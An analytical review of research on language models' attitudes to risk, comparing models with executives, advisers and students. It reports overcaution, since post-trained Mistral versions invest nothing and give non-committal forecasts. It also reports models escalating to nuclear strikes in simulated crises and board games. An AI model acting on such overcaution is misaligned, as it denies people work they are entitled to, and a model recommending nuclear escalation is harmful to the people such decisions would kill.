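Many business decisions are joint, and the effect of a model's caution then depends on how far the model gives way to its partner. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* studied this with a foraging game and Llama 3.3 70B. A player chooses one of nine locations, where location 1 is worth 1 point, location 2 is worth 4, and so on up to 81 points for location 9. The farther out the player goes, the more likely a predator is to attack, and a player who is attacked loses 10 points. Players know the rewards but have to learn the danger from experience.

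Each player first spent 120 rounds alone, half with a more dangerous predator and half with a less dangerous one, and then 60 rounds with a partner. In the joint rounds, each player predicted the other's choice and then made their own. The pair went to the midpoint of their two chosen locations and split a doubled reward or loss equally. The researchers compared the results with those of 764 people.

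Without special instructions, the model was somewhat more cautious than people. In the second half of the solo rounds, it chose location 4.3 on average, compared with 4.9 for people. It still earned slightly more than they did, 11.6 points a round against 11.4. But copies with a risk-seeking persona chose location 7.2 on average and earned 14.7 points, which suggests that the model without special instructions was giving up points for safety.

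To study compromise, the researchers gave other copies bold, neutral or cautious personas and formed 100 pairs of each of four kinds.

| Pair | Average joint location | Points per player per round | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold and bold | 7.1 | 15.7 | 56% |
| Bold and neutral | 6.0 | 15.8 | 44% |
| Bold and cautious | 5.9 | 15.9 | 42% |
| Cautious and neutral | 4.3 | 11.5 | 26% |

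A bold player paired with a cautious one earned as much as two bold players together, with far fewer attacks. The cautious copies gained the most from this pairing, because they had earned only 7.7 points a round alone.

Both members of a pair tended to move towards each other, but the cautious models moved farther, by 0.67 of a location on average against 0.36 for the bold ones. Among people, the bold members moved farther, by 0.54 against 0.34. If the bold and cautious copies had chosen as they did alone, their average midpoint would have been about 5.1. It was 5.9, which is closer to the bold member's preference.

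Going farther out earned larger rewards in this game, so a cautious copy may have moved for those rewards rather than in deference to a bolder partner. People responded to their partner's previous move, but the models showed no detectable response. The midpoint rule can also make a player look more cautious than she is, because if she wants the pair to end up at 5 and expects her partner to choose 7, she should choose 3. The researchers estimated how much weight each player gave to the partner's preference. For 42 per cent of the models, the weight was zero or negative, meaning that they ignored that preference or acted against it.

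The experiment used a single model from 2024 and set its attitudes to risk through instructions. It shows what can happen when a bold and a cautious agent share a decision, but a newer model without a persona might give way either less or more.

### Nuclear crises with a score

Simulated military crises seem to provide the clearest evidence that language models are not generally cautious. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for rival nations. All five escalated at first, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

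*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models over longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, the leaders forecast each other's moves and then chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level of escalation.

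| Model | Tactical nuclear strike or higher | Threat of a strategic strike or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The first column may overstate the use of weapons, because a threat to destroy cities ranks above a limited strike on Payne's scale. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but it twice chose a lesser nuclear action that the simulation's random accidents then escalated. Gemini reached all-out war once, by choice. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing.

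The rules explain much of this. Each turn, the side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap in escalation, and a large enough territorial lead wins the game. Conceding therefore usually loses territory, and civilian deaths do not affect the score. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, the players were told in the prompt that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. One of the two leaders' profiles also specified a high tolerance for risk.

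Deadlines greatly changed how GPT-5.2 played. It reached the level of a tactical strike in only one of its six open-ended games but in all eight games with a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games against other models and won six of the eight with a deadline. A leader who is about to lose can have reason to escalate without liking risk. Suppose victory counts as 100 and defeat as 0, and escalating gives a 30 per cent chance of victory and a 70 per cent chance of nuclear destruction. If destruction counts as 0, like any other defeat, escalating can only help. If it counts as −100, escalating is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 100 = −40, and a risk-neutral leader should accept defeat. The simulation leaves the value of destruction up to the model.

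The models' forecasts of their opponents' moves help to separate their beliefs about opponents from their attitudes to risk. On a scale that runs up to 1,000, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' next action by 43 points on average, while Gemini overestimated it by 55 and Claude was nearly unbiased. GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games may therefore be partly due to expecting too little aggression from its opponents, and Gemini's aggression partly due to expecting too much. Beliefs don't fully explain GPT-5.2's restraint, because it sometimes wrote that its opponent would see restraint as weakness and held back anyway.

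### When launching is the safe option

An extreme choice can be the one with the least risk. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional country in the last round of a board game. Only that country has nuclear weapons, its leaders expect to win, and a launch guarantees victory and rules out retaliation. The models made the decision 30 times in each of three situations. The table shows how often some of them launched when prompted in English.

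| Model | Losing badly | Level | Far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |

A country that is far ahead will win without launching, so a launch adds only certainty. Sonnet 4.6 gave this reason in one reply, writing that a launch "eliminates all uncertainty and secures victory with zero risk." If winning is all that matters, a risk-averse player would launch. On the same assumption, Opus 4.6 took a risk when the sides were level, because it gave up a guaranteed win.

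Moral concern explains the restraint better than any attitude to risk. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics, but some replies did. When Sonnet 4.6 was far ahead, it launched in 1 of the 13 cases where it used moral language and 11 of the 17 where it did not. With Japanese prompts that stated the same risks, it used moral language much more often and never launched when far ahead.

Models choose nuclear strikes far less often when no score rewards doing so. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios written by international relations experts, with five options ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. The models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, but every model used them in less than 2 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro used them in 1.9 per cent of answers and GPT-5.2 no more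 often than that, though both had launched nuclear strikes in most of Touchent's runs. The defenceless opponent, board-game setting and instruction to win in Touchent's runs probably contributed to the difference.

The answers were not scored, but they were often inconsistent, with only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts producing the same answer in all five repetitions. The share of nuclear threats and strikes averaged 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this gap a bias, because some of it may reflect a reasonable reading of the two countries' policies.

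People also escalate in such exercises. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of MBA students in four simulations, including a dispute over Greenland and a trade war between the United States and China. In the simulations with a second round, both the models and the students tended to choose more severe actions in that round. The models nevertheless justified their choices mainly in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk.

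## How human executives take risks, and how models compare

In company simulations, researchers have mostly compared models with students, because chief executives rarely have time for experiments. But a company deciding whether to rely on a model wants to know how it compares with its own managers. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) describes an August survey of US office workers who use AI, in which 32.8 per cent of 503 executives said they trust AI more than their own judgment, twice the share among ordinary staff. The survey did not cover whether they follow AI's advice in large decisions. If they do, a model that is more cautious than they are will make their companies more cautious too.

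### What managers mean by risk

Managers don't usually think about risk the way tests based on bets assume. *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987) reports that managers pay little attention to estimates of each outcome's probability. Their choices depend heavily on whether they are thinking about a performance target, and they distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling.

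A target, like a debt that a firm has to repay, can make the same person look cautious one year and reckless the next. A manager choosing between a sure $8 million and an even chance of $20 million or nothing will prefer the sure sum if her target is $7 million and the gamble if it is $12 million, so no single coefficient of risk aversion would describe her choices in both years.

The distinction between risk-taking and gambling also makes tests that use bets harder to interpret. A manager who would never stake company money on a coin toss might approve a factory with the same odds, perhaps because she expects to influence the result. Her answers to a list of lotteries would make her look more cautious than she is at work. Unlike the managers March and Shapira describe, the newest models usually work out the expected value and follow it.

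### Chief executives and everyone else

Chief executives are, by their own account, much more willing to take risks than most people. Graham, Harvey and Puri (2013), in *Managerial Attitudes and Corporate Actions*, gave senior executives personality tests and asked them questions about risk. According to The Daily Stat's *CEOs Are Different from Us (and from CFOs)* (2013), 9.8 per cent of the chief executives counted as risk-averse, compared with 64 per cent of people of similar age.

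"Risk-averse" probably describes only quite extreme caution here. The 64 per cent matches a 1997 study by Barsky and colleagues, which Graham and colleagues used for comparison. In it, about 64 per cent of people refused to swap a secure income for an even chance of doubling it or losing a fifth of it. Under the CRRA formula, only someone with an r above about 3.8 should refuse. If the same cut-off applies to the executives, one with an r of 3 would be among the 90 per cent not classed as risk-averse, even though she would pick the safer lottery in the first nine rows of Holt and Laury's list.

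Executives' attitudes to risk seem to be connected with what their companies do. Graham and colleagues found that companies with more risk-tolerant chief executives start more mergers and acquisitions, and that these executives are more likely to run fast-growing companies. They could not tell whether such executives make companies grow or growing companies hire them.

*Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship* (Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag, 2016) tested 910 entrepreneurs, 397 managers and 981 employees in a Dutch experiment with bets that could pay real money. In one list of choices, participants chose between an even chance of €300 or nothing and a sure amount that rose from €25 to €250. Researchers later used a similar ladder with models. In a second list, participants could accept or refuse an even chance of winning €6 or losing an amount between €1 and €10.

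| Group | Self-rated risk aversion (0–10) | Average certainty equivalent of the €300 bet | Bets with a possible loss refused, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneurs | 3.10 | €125–150 | 4.77 |
| Managers | 3.69 | €125–150 | 5.08 |
| Employees | 4.20 | €100–125 | 5.29 |

Entrepreneurs thought of themselves as much bolder than managers, but the two groups made about the same choices in the first list. The only difference was that entrepreneurs were a little more willing to risk a loss. Someone who weighed losses and gains equally would refuse four or five of the ten bets in the second list. All three groups refused about that many, so they were close to neutral about small losses. Koudstaal and colleagues also measured aversion to unknown odds and found no difference between the groups once they accounted for age, education, income and similar factors.

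The first list allows a rough comparison with models. If its gamble is scaled down to an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, the managers' certainty equivalent is between 8.3 and 10 tokens and the employees' is between 6.7 and 8.3. GPT-4.1's 7.57 is in the employees' range, and GPT-5.6's 9.49 is in the managers'. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were in the managers' range when the tokens were their own (9.10 and 9.60) and in the employees' range when they chose for a person (7.98 and 7.76).

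The comparison is approximate because the prizes and the steps between sure amounts differed. The participants also had only a small chance of being paid, 1 in 62 for entrepreneurs and managers and 1 in 196 for employees, though they did not know these odds. Averages are also a poor guide to any one manager, since the standard deviation across all participants was almost three steps of the list, or about €69.

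### A $100 million investment

Executives seem far more cautious with their company's money. *A bias against investment?* (Koller, Lovallo and Williams, 2011) reports a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey of more than 1,500 executives, nearly two thirds of them at companies with over $1 billion in yearly revenue. McKinsey asked them the highest risk of loss they would accept on an investment that could lose $100 million or gain $400 million. Most chose a figure between 1 and 20 per cent.

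Koller and colleagues calculate that the $100 million investment is worth making if the risk of loss is no higher than 75 per cent. This is right if the $400 million return includes the original $100 million, because a 25 per cent chance of $400 million is worth $100 million. If the $400 million is in addition to the original $100 million, the limit is 80 per cent.

Ordinary loss aversion can't explain this much caution. Someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains should accept up to a 60 per cent risk of loss. Someone who accepts no more than 20 per cent would have to weigh losses 12 times as heavily as gains.

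The CRRA formula gives another way to compare these answers with other results. Let q be the highest risk of loss that a chooser accepts. At that point, keeping $100 million is exactly as good as a 1 − q chance of $400 million, so

100^(1−r) = (1 − q) × 400^(1−r).

| Chooser | r | Highest risk of loss accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0 | 75% |
| Dutch managers, from the €300 bet | 0–0.21 | 67–75% |
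| GPT-4.1, from the 20-token bet | 0.29 | 63% |
| GLM 5.2, from the $400 bet | 0.62 | 41% |
| Most executives in the McKinsey survey | 0.84–0.99 | 1–20% |

By this table, even GLM 5.2, the most cautious of the newer models on bare numbers, would take more risk than most of the executives. But the models' figures come from small bets, and several models become more cautious as the sums grow. Based on its choices about $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol has an r of about 0.6 and would accept a 43 per cent risk of loss. Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Sonnet 5 have an r above 1 at that size, so the formula predicts that they would refuse any risk of ending up with nothing. The same models can therefore look more cautious or much bolder than executives, depending on which of their choices go into the formula.

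The executives gave similar answers when the possible loss was $10 million and the gain $40 million. Their caution is harder to defend here, because a large company can make many investments of that size. Suppose it can make 20, each of which costs $10 million and has a 60 per cent chance of returning $40 million, but returns nothing if it fails. Most of the executives would refuse each one. Together the investments would cost $200 million and return $480 million on average, and if they succeed or fail independently, the chance of losing money overall is about 1 in 3,000. McKinsey's *Overcoming a bias against risk* calls this mistake narrow framing, which means judging a project on its own when it is one of many.

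Managers may also refuse risky projects to protect themselves. *Are Firms Too Risk-Averse?* (Conversable Economist, 2020) explains that one failed project could give the board an excuse to replace them, which makes cost-cutting, small changes to existing products and copies of rivals' products more attractive. Suppose success would bring a manager a $200,000 bonus and failure would cost her a job worth $1 million to her. Even if she is risk-neutral, it is in her interest to approve the project only when the risk of failure is below about 17 per cent. Most of the executives gave a range that includes this figure, so we can't tell from the survey how much of their caution was a dislike of risk and how much was a sensible response to their incentives.

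Paying managers in shares doesn't necessarily solve this. Parrino, Poteshman and Weisbach built a model based on data from public companies in *Measuring Investment Distortions When Risk-Averse Managers Decide Whether to Undertake Risky Projects*. In the model, risk-averse managers paid in shares still prefer safe projects, even when the company's lenders would bear some of the losses from failure. In *A View Inside Corporate Risk Management*, Bodnar, Giambona and colleagues (2019) asked managers why they reduce risk and found that the managers' personal risk aversion played a part.

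Executives can therefore be bolder than most people and still too cautious for their shareholders. Someone with an r of 0.9 is far bolder than the 64 per cent of the public who would not risk a fifth of their income to double it. But the same r is much too high for a large company, which should be close to risk-neutral. Kahneman, Koller and Lovallo (2020) cite the McKinsey survey as evidence of a "bias toward low-risk investments" and argue that this bias costs companies a lot of money.

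About 80 per cent of the chief executives in Graham and colleagues' survey were very optimistic. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid choices and bold forecasts* that decision-makers are often both too cautious about risk and too hopeful about their plans, because they treat each decision as unique. The two mistakes can partly cancel out. An executive who insists on an 80 per cent chance of success, but overestimates every chance by 20 percentage points, will accept projects with a chance as low as 60 per cent. If a model gave her accurate forecasts and she kept her 80 per cent rule, she would invest less than before, even though the model had no bias towards low risk. A company that uses AI only for forecasting could therefore make its excessive caution worse.

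### GPT-4o runs a car company

One of the first direct comparisons between a model and human managers suggests that the model was not cautious enough. In the experiment behind Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024), GPT-4o and 344 students and bank managers ran companies in a simulated car industry that drew on real data about prices, sales and disruptions such as COVID-19. GPT-4o did better than the people on most measures, including profit and market share, but it handled sudden shocks badly and was fired sooner.

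GPT-4o was very cautious with bets, so its dismissal is surprising if a model has the same attitude to risk in everything it does. It may have expanded too far and kept too little in reserve, or it may have reacted poorly once the shock arrived, which would be a failure of planning.

GPT-4o's earlier dismissal doesn't by itself show that it took too much risk, because whether more caution would have earned more depends on how often shocks occur. Suppose a bold strategy earns $12 million in every normal year but leads to dismissal at the first shock. A careful strategy earns $8 million in normal years and nothing in a shock year, and never leads to dismissal. If a shock hits one year in ten, the bold strategy earns about $70 million on average over ten years and the careful one earns $72 million. If a shock hits one year in twenty, the bold strategy earns about $91 million and the careful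 one earns $76 million.

The result is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4o is several generations old. But it shows that a model that is cautious with bets can still expose a company it runs to dangerous risk, as GPT-5.4 later did when it let a lender run out of cash.

### Private bankers and their clients

Comparing models with financial advisers tests advice more directly, because advisers recommend risks for other people as part of their job. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) compared 190 advisers at private banks in Western Europe with GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2 Flash-Lite. The advisers and models received the same descriptions of ten fictional clients, including details such as age, wealth, income and investment experience, and chose one of seven portfolios for each client, from 1 (safest) to 7 (riskiest).

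The researchers tested the models with and without a description of a real adviser from the study in the prompt. The description included the adviser's age, gender, career and personal investments, but the researchers instructed the model to ignore any bias from this background. The last column below shows what 100,000 invested in the average recommended portfolio would be worth after 20 years, using the researchers' assumptions about returns.

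| Who recommended | Average portfolio | Value after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Human advisers | 3.68 | 230,600 |
| GPT-4o, no adviser described | 3.50 | 222,700 |
| Gemini, adviser described | 3.02 | 201,000 |
| GPT-4o, adviser described | 2.81 | 192,800 |
| Gemini, no adviser described | 2.53 | 181,900 |

The models recommended safer portfolios than the human advisers in every condition, but the gap varied with the prompt. Describing an adviser in the prompt lowered the average risk of GPT-4o's recommendations by about 0.7, several times its original gap with the humans, and raised Gemini's by 0.5. With the adviser described, Gemini also recommended the riskiest portfolios more often when the adviser's own investments were risky, even though those investments have nothing to do with the client. Human advisers have the same fault, as those with more of their own money in shares also put more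 of their real clients' money in shares.

The models adjusted less to the client than the advisers did. For each portfolio that the advisers moved up, GPT-4o moved up by about half a portfolio and Gemini by a little over a third. The line that the researchers fitted to GPT-4o's answers without an adviser gives about 2.6 for a client whom the humans put in portfolio 2, and about 4.8 for one whom they put in portfolio 6. GPT-4o was slightly bolder than the advisers with the most cautious clients and much more cautious with the boldest, a pattern that a simple average hides.

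Baeckström and Matkovskyy suggest that the models chose safer portfolios because they rated clients as less willing to take risks than the advisers did. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models rated clients' risk tolerance at 2.6 to 2.8 on average, against 3.15 for the advisers. But clients whom advisers rated as more tolerant tended to get lower ratings from the models, as if the models had applied the scale in reverse. If they did, their corrected averages would be 3.2 to 3.4, higher than the advisers', and low ratings of risk tolerance could not explain the safer portfolios.

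The cost of the models' caution is also uncertain. The paper's abstract puts the loss after 20 years at about 1 to 7 per cent, but the detailed calculation gives 3 to 21 per cent. Baeckström and Matkovskyy argue that the safer portfolios offer little protection in return for the lost growth. However, their volatility estimates leave out how assets rise and fall together, and under their one-year assumptions the riskier portfolios are less volatile than the safer ones. Safer portfolios might well protect clients more than these figures suggest.

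The advisers' recommendations are not necessarily right either. The advisers made them in 2019 and early 2020, knowing the clients were fictional. They held 41 per cent of their own money in shares, while their real clients held only 28 per cent. The study is good evidence that these two models were more cautious than the advisers, but weaker evidence that the models were too cautious.

### Who can stand in for an executive

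Students are the easiest people to recruit, but they may be slightly more cautious than professionals. Baeckström and Matkovskyy also gave their cases to 114 summer-school students, who recommended portfolios averaging 3.42, slightly safer than the advisers' 3.68. Most were about 21 years old, so they are a poor guide to MBA students, let alone chief executives. The MBA students in the battery game had more relevant training, but their decisions put no real job or company at risk.

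Advisers such as private bankers are used to choosing risks for others, but their clients have different needs from a company's shareholders. A model that takes as much risk as private bankers do could therefore still be too cautious for a large company.

Finance chiefs also differ from chief executives. In Graham and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent of finance chiefs were very optimistic, compared with 80 per cent of chief executives. The two finance professionals who played EnterpriseArena are also a very small sample. If executives vary as much as the participants in the Dutch experiment, an estimate of their average certainty equivalent for the €300 bet based on two executives could easily be €95 too high or too low. Getting within about €12 would take roughly 120 executives.

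Even large studies include few top executives. Only 66 of the 397 Dutch managers were chief executives. They made choices similar to those of the other managers and were less risk-averse than employees. The gap between chief executives and employees could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of the estimate to almost twice the estimate.

Neither the car game nor the study of advisers gave sitting chief executives and models the same risky choice. Such a comparison would show whether handing a decision to a model makes a company more or less cautious, but not whether the executive or the model is right. An executive who accepts at most a 20 per cent risk of losing $100 million for the chance of $400 million is a poor standard, and a model that matched her exactly could still cost shareholders a great deal.

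## What makes a model cautious, and what changes it

Post-training may make a model more cautious. A model that learns to refuse dangerous requests and admit what it doesn't know might pick up a general habit of holding back, which could affect how it chooses between bets. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, tested this by giving several models a little extra training of this kind and measuring their attitude to risk before and after. The paper is the newest version of their 2024 survey and now covers 50 models.

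### Training on 178 questions

The extra training used 178 questions, of which 58 were about harmlessness, 59 about helpfulness and 61 about honesty. Each had a good answer and a bad one. For a question about how to build a bomb, for example, the good answer is a refusal. Ouyang and colleagues worked mainly with Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023 that had received little training of this sort. They trained one version on each quality and a combined version on all three. On questions not used in training, the original model preferred the good answer about half the time and the combined version at least 95 per cent of the time.

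The researchers then gave every version five tests, 100 times each. In one test, the model gets $10 to invest in an asset with a 33 per cent chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67 per cent chance of losing it. Each dollar invested gains about 15 cents on average, so a risk-neutral chooser invests everything. This fixes a flaw in the 2024 version, where the asset had no expected gain. Another test has six options with even odds, from a sure 28 (option 1) to either 2 or 70 (option 6). The expected value rises from 28 for option 1 to 36 for options 5 and 6.

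| Test | Original | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls itself risk-averse (out of 100) | 35 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stated willingness to take risks (0–10) | 6.28 | 6.27 | 7.02 | 6.03 | 4.05 |
| Amount invested out of $10 | $5.65 | $3.62 | $4.71 | $3.77 | $1.05 |
| Average option chosen (1–6) | 4.50 | 4.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Share fund over Treasury bonds (0–10) | 5.84 | 5.40 | 6.92 | 6.26 | 3.49 |

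The combined version is the most cautious, or tied for most cautious, on every test. It called itself risk-averse all 100 times, up from the 98 per cent that Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2024. Under the CRRA formula, investing $5.65 implies an r of about 0.12, and investing $1.05 implies an r of about 0.6. The combined version always chooses option 2, which gives up 6 of a possible 36 in expected value.

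The other versions fit the claim less well. The helpful version called itself risk-averse every time, yet it rated its willingness to take risks higher than the original model did. Both the helpful and honest versions also put more money into shares than the original. Training for a single quality therefore doesn't reliably make this model cautious. The combined version was trained on about three times as many examples as the others, so it differs from them in the amount of training as well as its content.

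This training seems to have done some damage. With $100 or $1,000 to invest, the combined version invested nothing in all 100 attempts. No value of r explains that, because the asset is favourable and even a very risk-averse person should invest a few cents. The unvarying answer may be more a stock reply than a preference. On general ability tests, the same version's score for judging the sentiment of a text fell from 70 to 17 per cent, and its score on riddles fell from 33 to 10. It would be useful to train Mistral on 178 geography questions and see whether it also stops investing, but Ouyang and colleagues don't describe a control like this.

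### Forecasts that fell to zero

To test whether the change matters in business, Ouyang and colleagues had each version of the model score 9,348 transcripts of earnings calls held by large American companies between 2015 and 2019. Each score rated how the company planned to change its capital spending over the next year, from −1 for a substantial decrease to 1 for a substantial increase. The average was 0.124 for the original model, 0.050 for the harmless version, 0.043 for the helpful one, 0.009 for the honest one and 0.001 for the combined one. The researchers conclude that too much training of this kind produces overcautious forecasts and could lead companies to invest too little.

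The scores don't establish that. Replies of "no change" and "no information is provided" both counted as 0. At least half of the combined version's transcripts scored 0, so it may have declined to guess. Honesty training could well teach that, and a model that has lost most of its ability to judge sentiment might do the same. The task didn't offer the model a gamble, so a low score can't show a dislike of risk.

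A lower average score didn't mean a worse forecast. A typical difference in score between two transcripts went with a difference in the companies' later spending that was almost three times as large for the harmless version as for the original model. The combined version's scores weren't significantly related to later spending. Even the best scores added very little to predictions based on the companies' past spending, cash flow and similar figures.

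### Five models and a trend line

Ouyang and colleagues repeated the training on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, then compared the rise in each model's share of good answers with the change in its risk-taking. A rise of ten percentage points went with a fall in risk-taking of 2 to 8 per cent of the scale, depending on the test. In the 8 per cent case, a model invested about 81 cents less of its $10.

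The estimate draws on more than 2,000 answers per test, but the trend line rests on only five points, because each of the five models has a single value for the change in its share of good answers. Mistral had the largest increase, so it strongly affects the slope. GPT-4o, at the other end, gave good answers more than 90 per cent of the time before the extra training. The training slightly lowered that share, and the model's attitude to risk barely changed. We can't tell from its result what further training would do to a model that already behaves well.

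The wider survey only weakly supports the claim. Models with a better safety ranking tended to be more cautious, but the ranking explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in caution. Of all 50 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet invested the most, $9.56 of its $10, even though its developer, Anthropic, did much to establish training for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The leading models of 2026 have had far more post-training than Mistral had, yet most of them are close to risk-neutral, which suggests that harmlessness training does not always make models more cautious. It may have made Mistral more cautious, but that effect looks like the result of a crude intervention on a small model and is a poor basis for predicting how GPT-5.6 will behave.

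It is still possible that harmlessness training pushes every model towards caution and that training in mathematics and reasoning pushes it back. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve of their models were risk-averse when they had no time to reason, which fits this idea. Mikaelson and colleagues also mention post-training and imitation of people as possible reasons why leading models grow more cautious as the sums rise. Researchers could separate the two influences by training four copies of one base model, one with harmlessness training, one with mathematics training, one with both and one with neither. If the copy with only harmlessness training were cautious and the copy with both were risk-neutral, both influences would be real.

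### When the story outweighs the numbers

Mikaelson and colleagues offer a competing explanation, based on the written reasoning described earlier. Older models could usually calculate the expected value but often based their choice on the story instead, while newer ones tend to choose by expected value.

Two language models, Qwen3.7-Max and Inkling, classified the replies. Both came from developers outside the seven model families being compared, and they weren't told which model had written each reply. A third model settled disagreements. The researchers used a category only if the two judges agreed on it well beyond chance. The categories they kept scored between 0.66 and 0.95 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

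One category, replies that discussed the story but still followed expected value, failed this test with a score of 0.22. The judges couldn't agree on whether the model had deliberately set the story aside. The study therefore can't distinguish a model that considers a client's debts and finds them irrelevant from one that mentions them in passing and ignores them, though the first is a much better adviser.

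When models choose cautiously, they often cite later effects that the stated numbers leave out, argue that a larger amount isn't proportionally more valuable, or appeal to duties or rules. In the pension story, Gemini 3.8 Flash described "capital preservation" as part of the fund's main task. Opus 5 turned down the risky fund for a safe 5 per cent a year by assuming a risk-aversion coefficient (r) of about 5. Its arithmetic was correct, since anyone with an r above about 2.8 should take the safe fund. But the story doesn't give the teachers' r, and Opus 5 seems to have inferred it from the role of a pension manager.

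Newer models sometimes go beyond the simple average. The researchers found 82 replies that calculated something better suited to the problem, such as a fund's value after ten years of compound growth. Most came from Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6. In 53 of the 82, the model still chose the option with the higher expected value.

This account explains older models' caution better than miscalculation does, and it could be true alongside the post-training account, because it describes what changed in the models' replies but not which part of their training caused the change. Harmlessness training could be what taught older models to put a patient's safety or a teacher's pension above the numbers.

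The account also depends on whether a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its choice, and *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In the study, Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, read news articles, forecast 14 economic variables and rated how much each of 46 topics had mattered to its forecast. For four of the variables, the ratings had no significant relation to the topics that had influenced the forecast internally. Larger models may describe themselves better, but a model's stated reason for choosing the safe option is at best a clue to the cause.

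### Telling a model to take more risk

The easiest way to change a model's attitude to risk is to tell it which attitude to adopt. Ouyang and colleagues told each version of Mistral that it was a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse agent and repeated the tests. The original model invested $8.76, $7.16 and $1.78 respectively. The harmless version responded more strongly, investing $9.00, $4.39 and $0.10. The combined version invested nothing under any of the three instructions, less than the $1.05 it had invested with no instruction.

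The researchers conclude that training for good behaviour creates a caution that prompts can't easily override. That is true of the combined version, and the honest version also invested about $4 whatever it was told. The harmless and helpful versions mostly followed the prompts. The combined version did change how it described itself, rating its willingness to take risks at 6.22 when told to love risk and 4.08 when told to avoid it, so a company that checked its instructions by asking the model about its attitude would have wrongly concluded that they had worked.

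Another approach is to describe a person and let the model infer their attitude to risk. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, wrote 400 personas with the help of another model and gave them to two small open models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Llama labelled 44 per cent of the men and 4 per cent of the women risk-loving. It also put an average of $6.33 out of $10 into shares when playing a man and $5.11 when playing a woman.

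Liu and colleagues count this as a success, because studies of people also find that women are more cautious on average. But the differences in those studies are usually modest, and a gap between 44 and 4 per cent looks more like a stereotype. An adviser that worked this way would steer many women into investments that are too safe for them.

The difference between male and female personas disappeared when they chose between a bet and a ladder of sure amounts. One bet paid $200 with a 30 per cent chance and $100 otherwise, and the sure amounts nearest its expected value of $130 were about $126 and $141. Two personas with certainty equivalents of $127 and $140 would give identical answers, so the ladder may have been too coarse to detect a difference between them.

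It is also hard to adjust a model's caution precisely through instructions. Chen and colleagues asked Gemma to choose between a fund that tracks the American stock market and US government bonds. They told it to be 10 per cent more risk-averse than usual, then 20 per cent, and so on, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. The probability barely changed at some steps and jumped at others. GPT-5.5 showed similar jumps, even with finer steps. This is unsurprising because "20 per cent more risk-averse" has no agreed meaning. It would be clearer to tell the model to maximise expected value, or to give it the client's wealth and a utility function.

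### Training a model to match a person

Liu and colleagues also tried to train their two models to choose as each persona would. They first had the model label every persona as risk-seeking, risk-neutral or risk-averse. They then paired the persona with one statement that fitted the label, such as "It feels thrilling to place risky bets or gambles", and one that didn't. The training method, direct preference optimization, raises the probability of the fitting statement relative to the other one. It does this by reducing

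loss = −log σ(c × [log(π(m)/π₀(m)) − log(π(n)/π₀(n))]).

Here m is the matching statement and n is the non-matching one. π is the probability the model now gives a statement, and π₀ is the probability it gave before training. c is a constant, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Before training, the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the matching statement and halves that of the non-matching one, the bracket becomes log 4, or about 1.39. With c = 1, the loss then falls to about 0.22.

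The researchers tested the result on new personas and fitted prospect theory's formula to the models' choices between bets. The table shows the weight on losses relative to gains. For a typical person, this is about 2.

| Persona | Llama 3 8B, before and after | OLMo 2 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Bold about gains and losses | 0.42 → 0.16 | 1.03 → 0.98 |
| Bold about gains, careful about losses | 0.53 → 0.74 | 1.05 → 1.07 |
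| Careful about gains, bold about losses | 0.31 → 0.13 | 1.03 → 1.01 |
| Careful about gains and losses | 0.32 → 0.55 | 1.03 → 1.09 |

Every change was in the right direction, and the models' scores on a broad test of academic knowledge stayed the same. But the changes were large only for Llama, and even its imitation was far from realistic. The trained Llama still gave losses only about half the weight of gains when it played personas careful about both, such as Emma, a 40-year-old accountant who prefers government bonds.

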